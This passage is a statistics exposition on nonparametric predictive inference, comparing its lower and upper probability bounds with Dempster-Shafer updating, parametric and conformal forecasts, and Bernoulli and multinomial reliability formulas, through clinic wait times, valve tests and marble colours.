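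Loots and Coolen explain how the terms of NPI correspond to Shafer's. An assignment of masses to intervals is called an M-function in NPI and a basic probability assignment in Shafer's theory, where the intervals that carry mass are called focal elements. Lower and upper probability correspond to belief and plausibility. Augustin and Coolen proved that the bounds from A(n) are coherent and totally monotone. Total monotonicity is the property that characterises belief functions.

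The two theories agree on forecasts of the next observation and can also agree on how to update on a new one. Shafer's theory combines two sources of evidence by Dempster's rule. For each pair of sets, one from each source, the rule multiplies their masses and assigns the product to their overlap. It then discards pairs that do not overlap and rescales the remaining masses to sum to 1. Suppose a tenth patient waits 33 minutes. On its own, this wait gives mass 0.5 to "under 33" and 0.5 to "over 33". Combining this evidence with the ten gaps splits the gap from 31 to 38 in two and leaves eleven pieces with mass 0.05 each, or 1/11 after rescaling. NPI gets the same answer by adding 33 to the sorted list and applying A(10).

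The theories disagree when the new information is about the next wait itself. Suppose the next patient has already waited 20 minutes and asks how likely she is to wait more than 40. Coolen's lower probability for B, given that C has happened, is

L(B and C) / [L(B and C) + U(C but not B)]

and the upper probability swaps the roles of L and U. For the patient, the lower probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29, and the upper one is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. Dempster's rule also gives a lower value of 0.29 but an upper value of only 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43.

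The difference comes from the gap between 19 and 22 minutes. Dempster's rule moves all of that gap's probability to the part above 20. Coolen's formula allows for the possibility that this probability lay entirely below 20, so that the patient's 20-minute wait has ruled it out. If it did, and the probability between 38 and 47 lay entirely above 40, the correct conditional probability would be exactly 0.5. A(9) permits that distribution, so Coolen's formula is the right one for reading the numbers as bounds on an unknown probability.

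## Interval and parametric forecasts from the same nine values

The clinic's nine waits were 12, 15, 19, 22, 26, 31, 38, 47 and 65 minutes. Under A(9), the probability that the next patient waits more than 40 minutes is between 0.2 and 0.3. Most statisticians would instead fit a family of distributions to the nine waits and report a single probability. The normal and the exponential are two common choices that need little arithmetic.

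### A forecast from the normal family

A normal curve has two parameters, its centre and its spread. The nine waits add up to 275 minutes, so their mean is 275/9 ≈ 30.56 minutes. The squared distances from the mean add up to about 2,326. Dividing this by 8, one less than the number of waits, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 17.05 minutes.

The quickest forecast treats these two estimates as the true values. Forty minutes is then 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve has 0.29 of its area beyond that point. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call this the plug-in method and explain that it ignores the sampling error in the estimates, so its intervals typically contain the next value too often or too rarely.

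The usual correction accounts for uncertainty in both the mean and the standard deviation. The mean of nine waits has one ninth the variance of a single wait, so the spread of the forecast grows to 17.05 × √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 17.97. Because the standard deviation is also uncertain, Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails, replaces the normal curve. Forty minutes is now 9.44/17.97 ≈ 0.53 units above the mean, and the area beyond that point, for a t distribution based on nine values, is 0.31.

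A Bayesian gets the same 0.31 by averaging over all normal curves with a prior proportional to 1/σ, which Jeffreys defended against Fisher. Tian and colleagues proved that the next value falls below upper limits calculated with this prior exactly as often as stated. The result holds for every family whose members differ only in location and scale, provided the data come from the chosen family.

The correction barely changes the forecast for 40 minutes, but it changes the forecast for much longer waits a great deal. The plug-in method gives a probability of about 1 in 43,000 to a wait of more than 100 minutes, while the t distribution gives about 1 in 420. The t distribution also gives a probability of 0.06 to a negative wait, because it has no lower limit.

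### A forecast from the exponential family

The exponential family rules out negative waits. It has one parameter, the rate λ, and the probability of a wait longer than x is e^(−λx). Exponential waits are memoryless, so a patient who has already waited 20 minutes has the same expected remaining wait as one who has just arrived.

Each wait x has density λe^(−λx). Multiplying the nine densities gives λ⁹e^(−275λ), since the waits add up to 275. A prior proportional to 1/λ turns this into weights of λ⁸e^(−275λ) for the possible rates. Averaging e^(−λx) with these weights gives

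P(next wait > x) = (275 / (275 + x))⁹

For 40 minutes this is (275/315)⁹ ≈ 0.29, and for 100 minutes it is (275/375)⁹ ≈ 0.06.

Even within one family, these numbers depend on the prior, and two priors that describe the same ignorance give different answers, as with the ice crystal. A prior spread evenly over the possible rates changes the power from 9 to 10 and lowers the probability of a wait of more than 40 minutes to 0.26. A prior spread evenly over the possible average waits changes the power from 9 to 8 and raises the probability to 0.34.

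### Comparing the forecasts

| The next wait lasts | NPI | Normal model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 40 minutes | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| more than 100 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| between 20 and 35 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| under 12 | exactly 0.1 | 0.17, including 0.06 below zero | 0.32 |
| between 12 and 65 | exactly 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The two parametric probabilities of a wait longer than 100 minutes both lie within NPI's bounds, but one is about 25 times the other. No patient waited longer than 65 minutes, so the difference comes almost entirely from the shapes of the two curves.

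The normal model gives a wait of more than 40 minutes a probability of 0.31, just outside the A(9) bounds, so accepting the normal forecast means rejecting equal gap probabilities for these data. The difference is too small to matter in practice. The exponential model differs much more from A(9), since it gives a wait under 12 minutes a probability of 0.32 where A(9) gives 0.1.

Coolen recommends using several models side by side and examining the assumptions behind any that conflict strongly with NPI. An exponential density is highest at zero, but none of the nine patients waited less than 12 minutes. If waits were exponential, the shortest of nine would make up at least this large a share of their total in only about 2% of samples, whatever the rate. The exponential model is therefore doubtful here, perhaps because every patient has to register first. Its poor fit does not show that 0.1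 is right.

The normal family's weakness is that it is symmetric, while the waits bunch at the short end and stretch out at the long end. A common remedy is to fit the normal curve to the logarithms of the waits. The same steps then give probabilities of 0.25 for a wait of more than 40 minutes, 0.03 for more than 100, 0.36 for between 20 and 35, 0.10 for under 12 and 0.82 for between 12 and 65. The first four agree with NPI to two decimals, and the last is close. The fitted model also rules out negative waits. But we chose this family after seeing how the others failed, and nine values are too few to tell whether it describes waits of two hours.

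The methods also react differently to a single extreme value. If a clerk types 650 instead of 65, NPI's bounds on the probability of waiting more than 40 minutes stay the same, but the normal forecast rises from 0.31 to 0.60 and the exponential forecast from 0.29 to 0.66, although only two of the nine waits exceed 40. If the 650 is genuine, it may be a sign that long waits are worse than previously thought, but NPI's bounds for 40 minutes would still not change.

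### What NPI does without, and what it still needs

The normal and exponential forecasts rest on several assumptions that NPI avoids:

- A family of distributions. NPI does not require the waits to follow a bell curve or any other formula.
- Parameters. There is no mean, standard deviation or rate to estimate, so there is no estimation error to correct.
- A prior. Nobody has to choose between spreading it over rates and over average waits.
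- Smoothness. Both models spread probability gradually between 38 and 47 minutes, while NPI leaves its position open.
- The shape of the tail. NPI gives the whole region above 65 minutes a probability of 0.1 and does not specify how quickly long waits become rare.

Three judgements remain, and Coolen doubts that any method of forecasting could remove the first two:

- The data are relevant. Waits recorded at a different clinic, or before this one changed its opening hours, may tell us little about the next patient.
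- The past and future waits are exchangeable.
- The values have an order. Without one there are no gaps. Minutes have an obvious order, but for other kinds of data the user of NPI has to assume an underlying one.

NPI and the parametric forecasts both depend on a way of representing the data and an exchangeability assumption. Coolen therefore does not claim that NPI's probabilities are objective. He would say that, given this representation and this assumption, the bounds for the clinic are 0.2 and 0.3.

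Narrow bounds do not show that the judgements are correct. Suppose the clinic records 999 waits in a year. The first 400 exceed 40 minutes, then a second doctor joins, and the other 599 are shorter. NPI gives the next patient a probability between 0.400 and 0.401 of waiting more than 40 minutes. The bounds are close because there are many observations, but anyone who knows about the second doctor would expect a short wait. As with the coin that switched from heads to tails, the user has to notice the change before accepting A(999).

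### Extremes and sample size

Because NPI makes fewer assumptions, it gives very little information about values beyond the largest observation. The top gap has no upper limit, so for any finite number of minutes t, the lower probability that the next wait is at most t cannot exceed 0.9. With nine waits, the clinic therefore cannot name a maximum wait and claim 95% certainty that the next patient will be seen within it.

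An interval from the smallest to the largest observation leaves out one gap at each end, so it contains the next observation with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Reaching 0.95 therefore takes 39 observations, since 38/40 = 0.95. A maximum wait leaves out only the top gap, so its probability is n/(n + 1), and 19 observations are enough. For 99% the numbers are 199 and 99. In general, an interval that leaves out j gaps at each end has probability (n + 1 − 2j)/(n + 1), a formula that Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja (2020) give for laboratory tests in *Reference range*.

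A reference range is the interval in which most healthy people's test results should lie, and laboratories often calculate it without assuming a distribution. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, a paper on tests of the electrical responses of the eye and brain, also gives 39 people as the minimum for this method. It warns that with only 39 people the two most extreme results become the limits, so one faulty measurement can move a limit a long way. The recommended minimum is 120.

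The parametric models give bounded 95% intervals from the nine waits, but they do not agree on the limits:

| Model | 95% interval for the next wait, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Normal | −11 to 72 |
| Normal, fitted to logarithms | 7 to 101 |
| Exponential | 0.8 to 139 |

The upper limits of 72, 101 and 139 minutes come from the same nine values, none of which exceeds 65 minutes. A manager who gets only one of these intervals might not realise how much it depends on the choice of distribution family.

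Rank-based methods in general have the same limitation. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, study it for conformal prediction, which uses ranks to build prediction sets with a guaranteed coverage rate. When the permitted error rate is below 1/(n + 1), the conformal interval is infinitely wide. This makes it useless to an engineer designing a flood barrier, who may need an error rate far below that threshold. Even slightly above the threshold, the calculated limit can vary greatly from sample to sample.

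Their solution is to add an assumption about the tail. Above some high threshold u, they approximate the probability of exceeding y by

P(exceeding u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, in which σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, shows that this distribution approximates the tails of a wide range of distributions if u is high enough.

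Suppose the clinic models the 0.1 probability above 65 minutes with a generalized Pareto tail with σ = 20. If ξ is 0, which makes the tail exponential, the probability of waiting more than four hours is about 1 in 63,000. If ξ is 0.5, it is about 1 in 290. Nine waits are too few to tell which value of ξ is closer to the truth.

With larger samples the fit improves, but it can still set the limit too low. Pasche and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for the limit and use its upper end. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the resulting coverage rate holds only under certain assumptions and as the sample size approaches infinity. The corresponding rate for ordinary conformal prediction holds for samples of any size.

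### How the bounds differ from other intervals

Readers can easily mistake "0.2 to 0.3" for one of the familiar kinds of interval in statistical reports. The exponential model provides an example of each kind for comparison.

Under that model, a fixed but unknown share of all waits, e^(−40λ), exceeds 40 minutes. A 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 0.10 to 0.55. Over many samples of nine waits, 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true share. A Bayesian who uses the prior 1/λ gets a 95% credible interval with the same ends, which means that, given the nine waits, the model and the prior, this clinic's share lies between 0.10 and 0.55 with probability 0.95. With another prior, the two intervals would differ.

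A prediction interval gives a range for the next wait itself. For the exponential model, the 95% prediction interval is 0.8 to 139 minutes. Tian and colleagues trace the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 article by Proschan, who pointed out that "confidence interval" usually refers to a parameter of the population.

NPI's 0.2 and 0.3 are bounds on the probability that the next wait exceeds 40 minutes, and they have no 95% confidence level. They are much closer together than 0.10 and 0.55, but they are not a margin of error around the share of long waits. A confidence interval for that share based only on the count of two long waits out of nine, without assuming a family of distributions, is wider than either, from 0.03 to 0.60.

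The difference arises because a predictive probability averages over the uncertainty about the share. In the exponential model, the forecast of 0.29 is the average of all possible shares, weighted by their probability. Gap probabilities are averages too. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* notes that if observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true probability of a gap varies from sample to sample and averages 1/(n + 1).

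The prediction interval is the familiar interval closest to NPI. Tian and colleagues state that the interval from the r-th to the s-th smallest observation contains the next value with probability (s − r)/(n + 1), whatever the continuous distribution. For the interval from 12 to 65 minutes, this is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, the same as NPI's answer. With a prediction interval, one chooses the 80% first and then finds the limits, whereas with NPI one chooses the event first and then calculates its probability. The prediction interval's 0.8 describes how often the method succeeds over many samples, and applying it to these nine waits requires assuming A(9).

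A 95% prediction interval also does not necessarily contain 95% of all future waits. Liu and colleagues simulated a million cases from normal data for each of several sample sizes. With samples of 100, about 45% of the prediction intervals contained less than 95% of the population. The 95% is again an average over intervals, some too narrow and others too wide. They recommend that laboratories instead use a tolerance interval, which is wider and contains at least 95% of the population with a confidence level the laboratory chooses, such as 95%.

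### Getting one number from the gaps

Sometimes the user needs a single probability, perhaps for a program that accepts nothing else. A(9) fixes the probability of each gap, so the user only has to add an assumption about how that probability is spread within the gap. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* similarly argues that conformal prediction sets become a distribution only after an additional choice.

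The simplest choice is to spread the probability evenly within the gap, which gave 0.28 for a wait of more than 40 minutes in the previous section. Seven of the nine minutes between 38 and 47 lie above 40, so the calculation is 0.2 + 0.1 × 7/9. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the time also gives 0.28. The choice hardly matters inside a short gap, but it almost entirely determines the forecast inside the top gap, which is why the earlier forecast for more than 100 minutes depended so heavily on the assumed longest wait.

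A single probability found this way always lies within NPI's bounds. *Posterior inference via Hill's prediction model* gives the lower bound as n/(n + 1) times the observed share, and the upper bound as 1/(n + 1) more than that. For more than 40 minutes, the bounds are 9/10 × 2/9 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Coolen sees an advantage in starting from the bounds, because the fall in imprecision shows how much an added assumption contributes. Here, assuming an even spread removes an imprecision of 0.1.

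Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who wrote the article on Hill's prediction model, use the even spread to estimate features of a whole population. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from the data nobody has seen, so they generate the missing data and calculate the answer from the completed set. Starting from n observed values between 0 and 1, they repeat three steps:

1. Choose one of the gaps at random, with equal probabilities.
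2. Draw a value evenly from within that gap.
3. Add the value to the list, which splits the gap in two.

When the list is long enough, the quantity of interest, such as the mean, is calculated from it. Each run completes the data set differently and so gives a different mean, and the spread of the means over many runs measures the uncertainty. The distribution of these means is used like a Bayesian posterior distribution, but it requires neither a prior nor a model of the observed data.

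One illustration starts with 50 values drawn from a known distribution between 0 and 1 and extends the list to 1,000. Repeating the extension 100 times gave 100 means and 100 variances. Another illustration fits a straight line to 50 simulated observations, with true coefficients of 2 and 0. The standard estimates from the 50 observations were 1.96 and −0.11, and the averages over the completed data sets were 1.99 and −0.04. Each illustration starts from a single simulated sample, so it shows that the procedure gives sensible answers but not how often its intervals would contain the true values.

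The generated values are not exchangeable at first, because the even spread makes their order matter slightly. Bissiri and colleagues proved that they become exchangeable in the limit as the list grows, which is enough for each run to converge to a definite distribution. The Bayesian bootstrap, an older technique, redraws only observed values, so for the clinic it would never produce a wait longer than 65 minutes.

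For the clinic, the procedure also captures the uncertainty that a single forecast leaves out. Whenever a new value lands in a region, that region gains a gap and becomes more likely to receive the next value, so different runs diverge. In very long runs, the share of waits above 47 minutes averages 0.2, the probability A(9) gives to the top two gaps, but the middle 95% of runs give shares from 0.03 to 0.48.

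The procedure needs a bounded range, and waits have no obvious maximum. For data that can take any value, Bissiri and colleagues first convert each x to e^x/(1 + e^x), which lies between 0 and 1, and convert the results back at the end. The conversion is an assumption about the tail, and the results depend on the unit of measurement. With the nine waits in hours, the probability of a wait of more than 100 minutes is about 0.06, but with the waits in minutes it is practically zero.

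## Forecasting several future observations and counts of successes

The procedure of Bissiri and colleagues adds future values to the list one at a time, and it must assume where each value falls within its gap. NPI can forecast several observations without that assumption by counting the possible orderings of past and future values.

Suppose the clinic wants to forecast its next two waits. Under A(9), the first has a probability of 1/10 of falling in each of the ten gaps. Wherever it falls, it splits a gap in two, and A(10) then gives the second wait a probability of 1/11 for each of the eleven gaps. Consider two outcomes:

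- Both waits fall between 47 and 65 minutes. The second has two pieces of that gap to fall into, so the probability is 1/10 × 2/11 = 1/55.
- One wait falls between 47 and 65 minutes and the other above 65. Either can come first, so the probability is 2 × 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/55.

The same arithmetic applies to any choice of gaps, so all 55 ways of placing two new waits among the nine old ones are equally probable. In general, n past and m future values have C(n+m, n) orderings, each with probability 1/C(n+m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Coolen traces this extension of A(n) to Hill and Dempster. Alqifari suggests picturing all n+m values as already existing, with n of them chosen at random and revealed.

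The lower probability of an event is the fraction of orderings in which it must happen, and the upper probability is the fraction in which it can. Both waits must last more than 40 minutes if they fall in the top two gaps, which happens in 3 of the 55 orderings, so the lower probability is 3/55, or about 0.05. Both can last more than 40 minutes if they fall in those gaps or the gap from 38 to 47, which happens in 6 orderings, so the upper probability is 6/55, or about 0.11.

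The future waits are not independent. If the first lasts more than 47 minutes, three of eleven gaps lie above 47 instead of two of ten, so the probability that the second also lasts more than 47 minutes rises from 0.2 to 0.27. If the waits were independent and each had a probability of 0.2 of exceeding 40 minutes, both would exceed 40 minutes with probability 0.04, which is below the lower bound.

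The longest of all n+m values is a future one with probability m/(n+m). At least one of the next nine patients will therefore wait longer than 65 minutes with probability 1/2, and at least one of the next 91 with probability 0.91. Again, the method does not determine how much longer. Forecasting 91 patients also requires assuming A(99) on the basis of nine waits. *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Asian options* (2020) uses A(n) repeatedly in the same way to forecast the future returns of a financial asset.

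### Bayes's table without the first ball

Many records contain only successes and failures, which have no gaps between them. Hill thought de Finetti had already solved this case, since someone who judges the trials exchangeable only needs to choose a prior for the success rate. Coolen (1998), in *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem*, showed how to forecast without that prior.

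Coolen started from a picture in Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay, in which the trials are balls on a table. An imaginary first ball, which Coolen calls "ball 0", marks a line. Each later ball is a success if it stops on one side of the line and a failure if it stops on the other, and the observer learns only the counts. Ball 0 is equally likely to stop anywhere, so it acts as a uniform prior for the success rate. Coolen kept the balls and the line but removed ball 0. He assigns no probabilities to the line's unknown position and instead uses A(n) to link the past balls to the future ones.

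Suppose a plant tests four valves of one type, and three open as they should. Two more valves of this type will go into a new machine. Imagine that each valve has a stiffness and opens if its stiffness is below some limit. The plant observes neither the stiffnesses nor the limit. Call the stiffnesses of the tested valves a, b, c and d, from lowest to highest. Since three valves opened, the limit lies between c and d.

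The two new valves can fall among the four tested ones in C(6, 2) = 15 equally probable ways. A new valve must open if it falls below c and cannot open if it falls above d. If it falls between c and d, the result depends on which side of the limit it is on.

| Stiffness of the two new valves | Orderings | New valves that open |
|---|---|---|
| both below c | 6 | 2 |
| one below c, one between c and d | 3 | 1 or 2 |
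| one below c, one above d | 3 | 1 |
| both between c and d | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| one between c and d, one above d | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| both above d | 1 | 0 |

Both new valves must open in six of the 15 orderings and can open in ten, so the probability of two successes is between 6/15 and 10/15. The bounds are 3/15 and 8/15 for exactly one success, and 1/15 and 3/15 for none.

Stiffness need not be a real property of the valves. *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk* (Coolen, 2011) treats it as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that underlies the observed result. No measurement can therefore support or refute the assumption of equal probabilities for the gaps between the imagined stiffnesses. The plant can check only whether the successes and failures look exchangeable.

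### The general formulas

Suppose n trials produced s successes, and we want the probability of exactly r successes in the next m trials. Coolen's bounds are

U(r successes) = C(s+r, r) × C(n−s+m−r, m−r) / C(n+m, n)

L(r successes) = C(s+r−1, r) × C(n−s+m−r−1, m−r) / C(n+m, n)

For the upper probability, r new values must be able to lie below the limit. They can fall among the s past successes or between the highest success and the limit, which gives s+1 places and C(s+r, r) arrangements. The other m−r values have n−s+1 places above the limit. For the lower probability, the new values must avoid the gap that contains the limit, which leaves s places below the limit and n−s above it. The formula for the lower probability applies only if the record contains at least one success and one failure.

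For the valves, the upper probability of one success is C(4, 1) × C(2, 1)/15 = 8/15, and the lower probability is C(3, 1) × C(1, 1)/15 = 3/15.

We cannot add these bounds to get the bounds for a set of counts. The upper probabilities of one and two successes add to 18/15, because four orderings allow either result and are counted twice. Aboalkhair (2012), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for System Reliability*, avoids this double counting by drawing each ordering as a path on a grid. Going from the lowest stiffness to the highest, the path takes a step to the right for each tested valve and a step up for each new one. The ordering "a, b, new, c, new, d" gives the path right, right, up, right, up, right.

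Three valves opened, so we look at the path after three steps to the right. This path is then at height 1 and rises to height 2 before moving right again, which means one or two new valves can open. In general, the heights a path visits in column s are the possible numbers of future successes.

An upper probability for several counts needs the number of paths that visit column s at one or more of the listed heights. For heights r₁ < r₂ < … < rₜ, the formula, which *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* also uses, is

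U = Σⱼ [C(s+rⱼ, s) − C(s+rⱼ₋₁, s)] × C(n−s+m−rⱼ, n−s) / C(n+m, n)

The subtracted term is 0 for the first height. For later heights, it removes the paths already counted at a lower height. For "at least one valve opens", the sum is (4 × 2 + 6 × 1)/15 = 14/15. The upper probability that no valve opens is 3/15, so by conjugacy the lower probability that at least one opens is 12/15.

Engineers call a system that works when at least k of its m components work a k-out-of-m system. If the machine needs only one of its two valves, its bounds are 12/15 and 14/15, and if it needs both they are 6/15 and 10/15. Aboalkhair also shows that the upper probability that such a system works after s successful tests equals the lower probability after s+1 successes in the same number of tests, so the intervals cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping. With four tests and a machine that needs both valves,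 the bounds for zero through four successes are 0 to 1/15, 1/15 to 3/15, 3/15 to 6/15, 6/15 to 10/15, and 10/15 to 1.

### Comparison with two single-number forecasts

A Bayesian with a uniform prior can use the same orderings if she puts ball 0 back. The limit is then another ball, which must fall between c and d. It has one possible place if neither new valve falls between c and d, two if one does and three if both do. The 15 orderings therefore give 21 arrangements, of which 3 produce no success, 8 produce one and 10 produce two. The R function *dpredBB* uses this prior by default for such forecasts.

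The plug-in method treats the observed share of 3/4 as the true success rate and the future trials as independent, which gives binomial probabilities.

| New valves that open | NPI | Uniform prior | Plug-in binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/15 to 3/15 (0.067 to 0.200) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| one | 3/15 to 8/15 (0.200 to 0.533) | 8/21 ≈ 0.381 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| two | 6/15 to 10/15 (0.400 to 0.667) | 10/21 ≈ 0.476 | 9/16 ≈ 0.563 |

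The uniform-prior answers all lie between the lower and upper probabilities. For any single count of successes, the Bayesian answer equals the upper probability times (n+1)/(n+m+1), and algebra shows that it is never below the lower probability. But the Bayesian does not accept A(n) for the stiffnesses. Once she knows that three of four valves opened, she gives probability 3/21 to the ordering with both new valves between c and d, and 1/21 to each of the ten orderings with neither valve there, whereas NPI gives every ordering 1/15.

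Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses a set of priors, also applies to yes-or-no trials. In *Nonparametric predictive comparison of proportions*, Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner report that at one setting this model often gives the same bounds as NPI, and they found no example in which NPI's bounds were narrower.

### Do the bounds always contain the empirical probability?

Coolen extends his claim about observed frequencies to any number of future trials, stating that the bounds always contain the empirical probability. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner (2007) repeat the claim in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Bernoulli quantities*. If the empirical probability is the plug-in binomial, the valve example contradicts the claim, because the plug-in probability of 1/16 is below the lower bound of 1/15.

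That miss is small, but another example in the same 2007 article gives a much larger one. A system needs all ten of its components to work, and the only evidence is that one of two tested components worked. The NPI bounds are 1/66 and 1/6. The plug-in probability is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, about one-fifteenth of the lower bound. With these test results, the plug-in probability lies between the bounds for systems of up to three components and below them for four or more.

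Coolen (2014), in *Nonparametric predictive reliability of series of voting systems*, says that his research on system reliability began in 2007, when he asked how likely a system that needs all m of its components is to work. He compared the answer when each component works with probability 0.5 to the answer when we know only that one of two tested components worked. In the second case, the success rate might be far above or below 0.5, and it affects all the components together. Ten components, for example, are therefore much more likely to all work than if the rate were known to be 0.5.

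The same dependence affects which spare parts engineers should add. In an example from Coolen (2011), a machine uses two types of component. In tests, both type A components worked, but only one of two type B components did. The first ten spares should all be type A, but the eleventh should be type B. If a machine with that many type A components still failed, type A would probably be much less reliable than its tests suggested, and adding more of them would not help much.

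A weaker version of the claim is true. For one future trial, the observed share of successes, s/n, always lies between the bounds. For m future trials, the bounds on the expected number of successes are ms/(n+1) and m(s+1)/(n+1), and the number implied by the observed share, ms/n, also lies between them. For the two new valves, the bounds are 1.2 and 1.6, and the observed share implies 1.5.

### One future trial and Laplace's rule

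With m = 1, the formulas reduce to

L(success) = s/(n+1) and U(success) = (s+1)/(n+1)

After three successes in four trials, the next valve has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of opening. The imprecision is 1/(n+1), as for any event with one endpoint inside a gap.

The uniform prior gives (s+1)/(n+2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession. For the valves it gives 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The rule always gives a value between NPI's bounds, but it moves the observed share towards 1/2, strongly so in small samples. After a single successful trial, the observed share is 1 and Laplace's rule gives 2/3, while NPI gives a range from 0.5 to 1. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, as for the untested coin.

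### Records without a failure

Suppose that 100 valves have passed their tests and none has failed. The limit then lies somewhere above the stiffest tested valve. A new valve can fail only if it is stiffer than all 100, so at least one of m new valves can fail only if the stiffest of all 100 + m is a new one. The general result is

U(at least one failure in m trials) = m/(n+m)

The lower probability is 0, because the limit may lie above every valve, new or old.

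| Future trials | NPI bounds for at least one failure | Uniform prior | Plug-in binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.091 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.498 | 0 |
| 900 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.899 | 0 |

The plug-in method assigns zero probability to a failure, however many valves the plant installs. The uniform prior gives almost exactly NPI's upper bound, so a Bayesian who uses it to express ignorance gets nearly the most pessimistic answer the bounds allow.

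After 100 successes in 100 trials, the upper probability of at least one failure in the next 100 is 0.5. The lower probability is 0, so this doesn't mean that a failure is as likely as not. Suppose exactly one of 200 valves is defective and half of them are tested. The defective valve is in the untested half with probability 1/2, so it would be unsurprising for all 100 tested valves to work. A hundred successes are strong evidence about the next trial, but they cannot rule out one defective valve among 200.

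For safety decisions, Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner recommend using the lower probability that the system works. If the system needs all m of its components and all n tests succeeded, this lower probability is n/(n+m). Reaching 0.99 for a system of eight components then takes 792 tests without a failure. Spare components reduce this number to 77 if the system needs any eight of nine components, and to 15 if it needs any eight of twelve.

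These figures assume that the tested components are exchangeable with those in the system. Aboalkhair notes that this typically requires tests under conditions similar to those of actual use. If a flood could disable all 12 components at once, 15 tests in a dry workshop would not justify a lower probability of 0.99.

### Why imprecision grows with the number of future trials

For a single future trial, the result is undetermined only if the new value falls in the gap that contains the limit. For several trials, at least k succeed if the k-th smallest new value lies below the limit, so the imprecision for this event is the probability that the k-th smallest value falls in that gap.

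Suppose a coin lands heads on 416 of 1,000 spins, this time with no suspicious pattern in the order of the results. The table gives the imprecision of a forecast that future spins will produce at least the same share of heads.

| Future spins | Event | Imprecision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.001 |
| 100 | at least 42 heads | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | at least 416 heads | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | at least 41,600 heads | 0.025 |

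A single new value is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 gaps. With 100,000 new values, the 41,600th smallest almost certainly falls near the point that separates the lowest 41.6% of all values from the rest. The limit's gap is in that region too, so this value is much more likely to fall in it than a single new value is. The imprecision stops growing at about 0.026, because the position of the 1,000 old values would remain uncertain even after an endless series of spins.

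Coolen writes that 1,000 spins give very little imprecision for one future spin but quite a lot for 100,000. The imprecision for the event in the table, 0.025, is still small. But the gap containing the limit holds m/(n+1) new values on average, about 100 for 100,000 spins, and the exact count of heads is uncertain by that amount. The probability that the number of heads is even therefore ranges from about 0.005 to about 0.995.

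Imprecision can also fall as the number of future trials grows. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner compared deaths after heart operations on infants at 12 medical centres. For two centres with nearly equal death rates, 26 of 157 and 36 of 217, they calculated bounds on the probability that the first would have more deaths than the second in the next m operations at each. The imprecision rose from 0.006 for one operation to 0.086 for 250. For two centres with very different rates, 43 of 181 and 67 of 740, it rose from 0.005 for one operation to 0.014 for ten and then fell to 0.001 for 250. Over 250 operations the centre with the higher rate is almost certain to have more deaths, so both bounds are close to 1 and therefore close to each other.

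## Forecasting categories, including ones not yet seen

The valve tests had two possible results, separated by a single limit on a line. With three or more categories, we would also have to decide their order along the line. Suppose we draw ten marbles from a large bag and get 6 blue, 3 red and 1 green, and assume for now that the bag holds no other colours. If the line runs red, blue, green, then under A(10) the probability that the next marble is red is between 3/11 and 4/11. If it runs blue, red, green, the bounds are 2/11 and 4/11, because red then has a neighbour on each side. The colours have no natural order, so there is no reason to prefer either answer.

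Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, solve this by joining the ends of the line into a circle, so that no category is at an end. Multinomial data are data that fall into several categories.

### The probability wheel

Coolen and Augustin picture a wheel divided into coloured segments, with a spinning arrow that is equally likely to stop at any point. The probability of blue is the fraction of the wheel that the blue segment covers. Each colour has exactly one segment, but the number, sizes and order of the segments are unknown.

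We can imagine each marble drawn as a line on the wheel where the arrow stopped. We do not know where the lines are, but lines of the same colour must lie next to each other because each colour has only one segment.

The ten lines cut the wheel into ten arcs. Circular A(n) is the assumption that the next observation falls in each of the n arcs with probability 1/n. A circle has no ends, so there are n arcs instead of n+1 gaps, as with the accident times on the 24-hour clock. Like A(n), circular A(n) is a post-data assumption based on exchangeability.

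### Bounds for a single colour

The six blue lines lie side by side, so the five arcs between them are wholly blue. The arcs on either side of this block separate a blue line from a line of another colour, and either arc could be entirely blue or not blue at all. The probability that the next marble is blue is therefore between 5/10 and 7/10. For a category seen c times in n observations, the bounds are

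L = (c − 1)/n and U = (c + 1)/n

except that L cannot fall below 0 and U cannot exceed 1. For red they are 0.2 and 0.4, and for green 0 and 0.2.

Green's lower probability is 0 because there is only one green line, so no arc lies between two green lines and the green segment may be extremely thin. This can make sense even though the bag certainly contained a green marble. If the bag held a million marbles, all of different colours, some colour would still come up on each draw, and seeing it once would tell us almost nothing about whether it would come up again. Coolen and Augustin argue that any positive lower probability for a colour seen once would require a judgement about how many colours there are, which they want to avoid.

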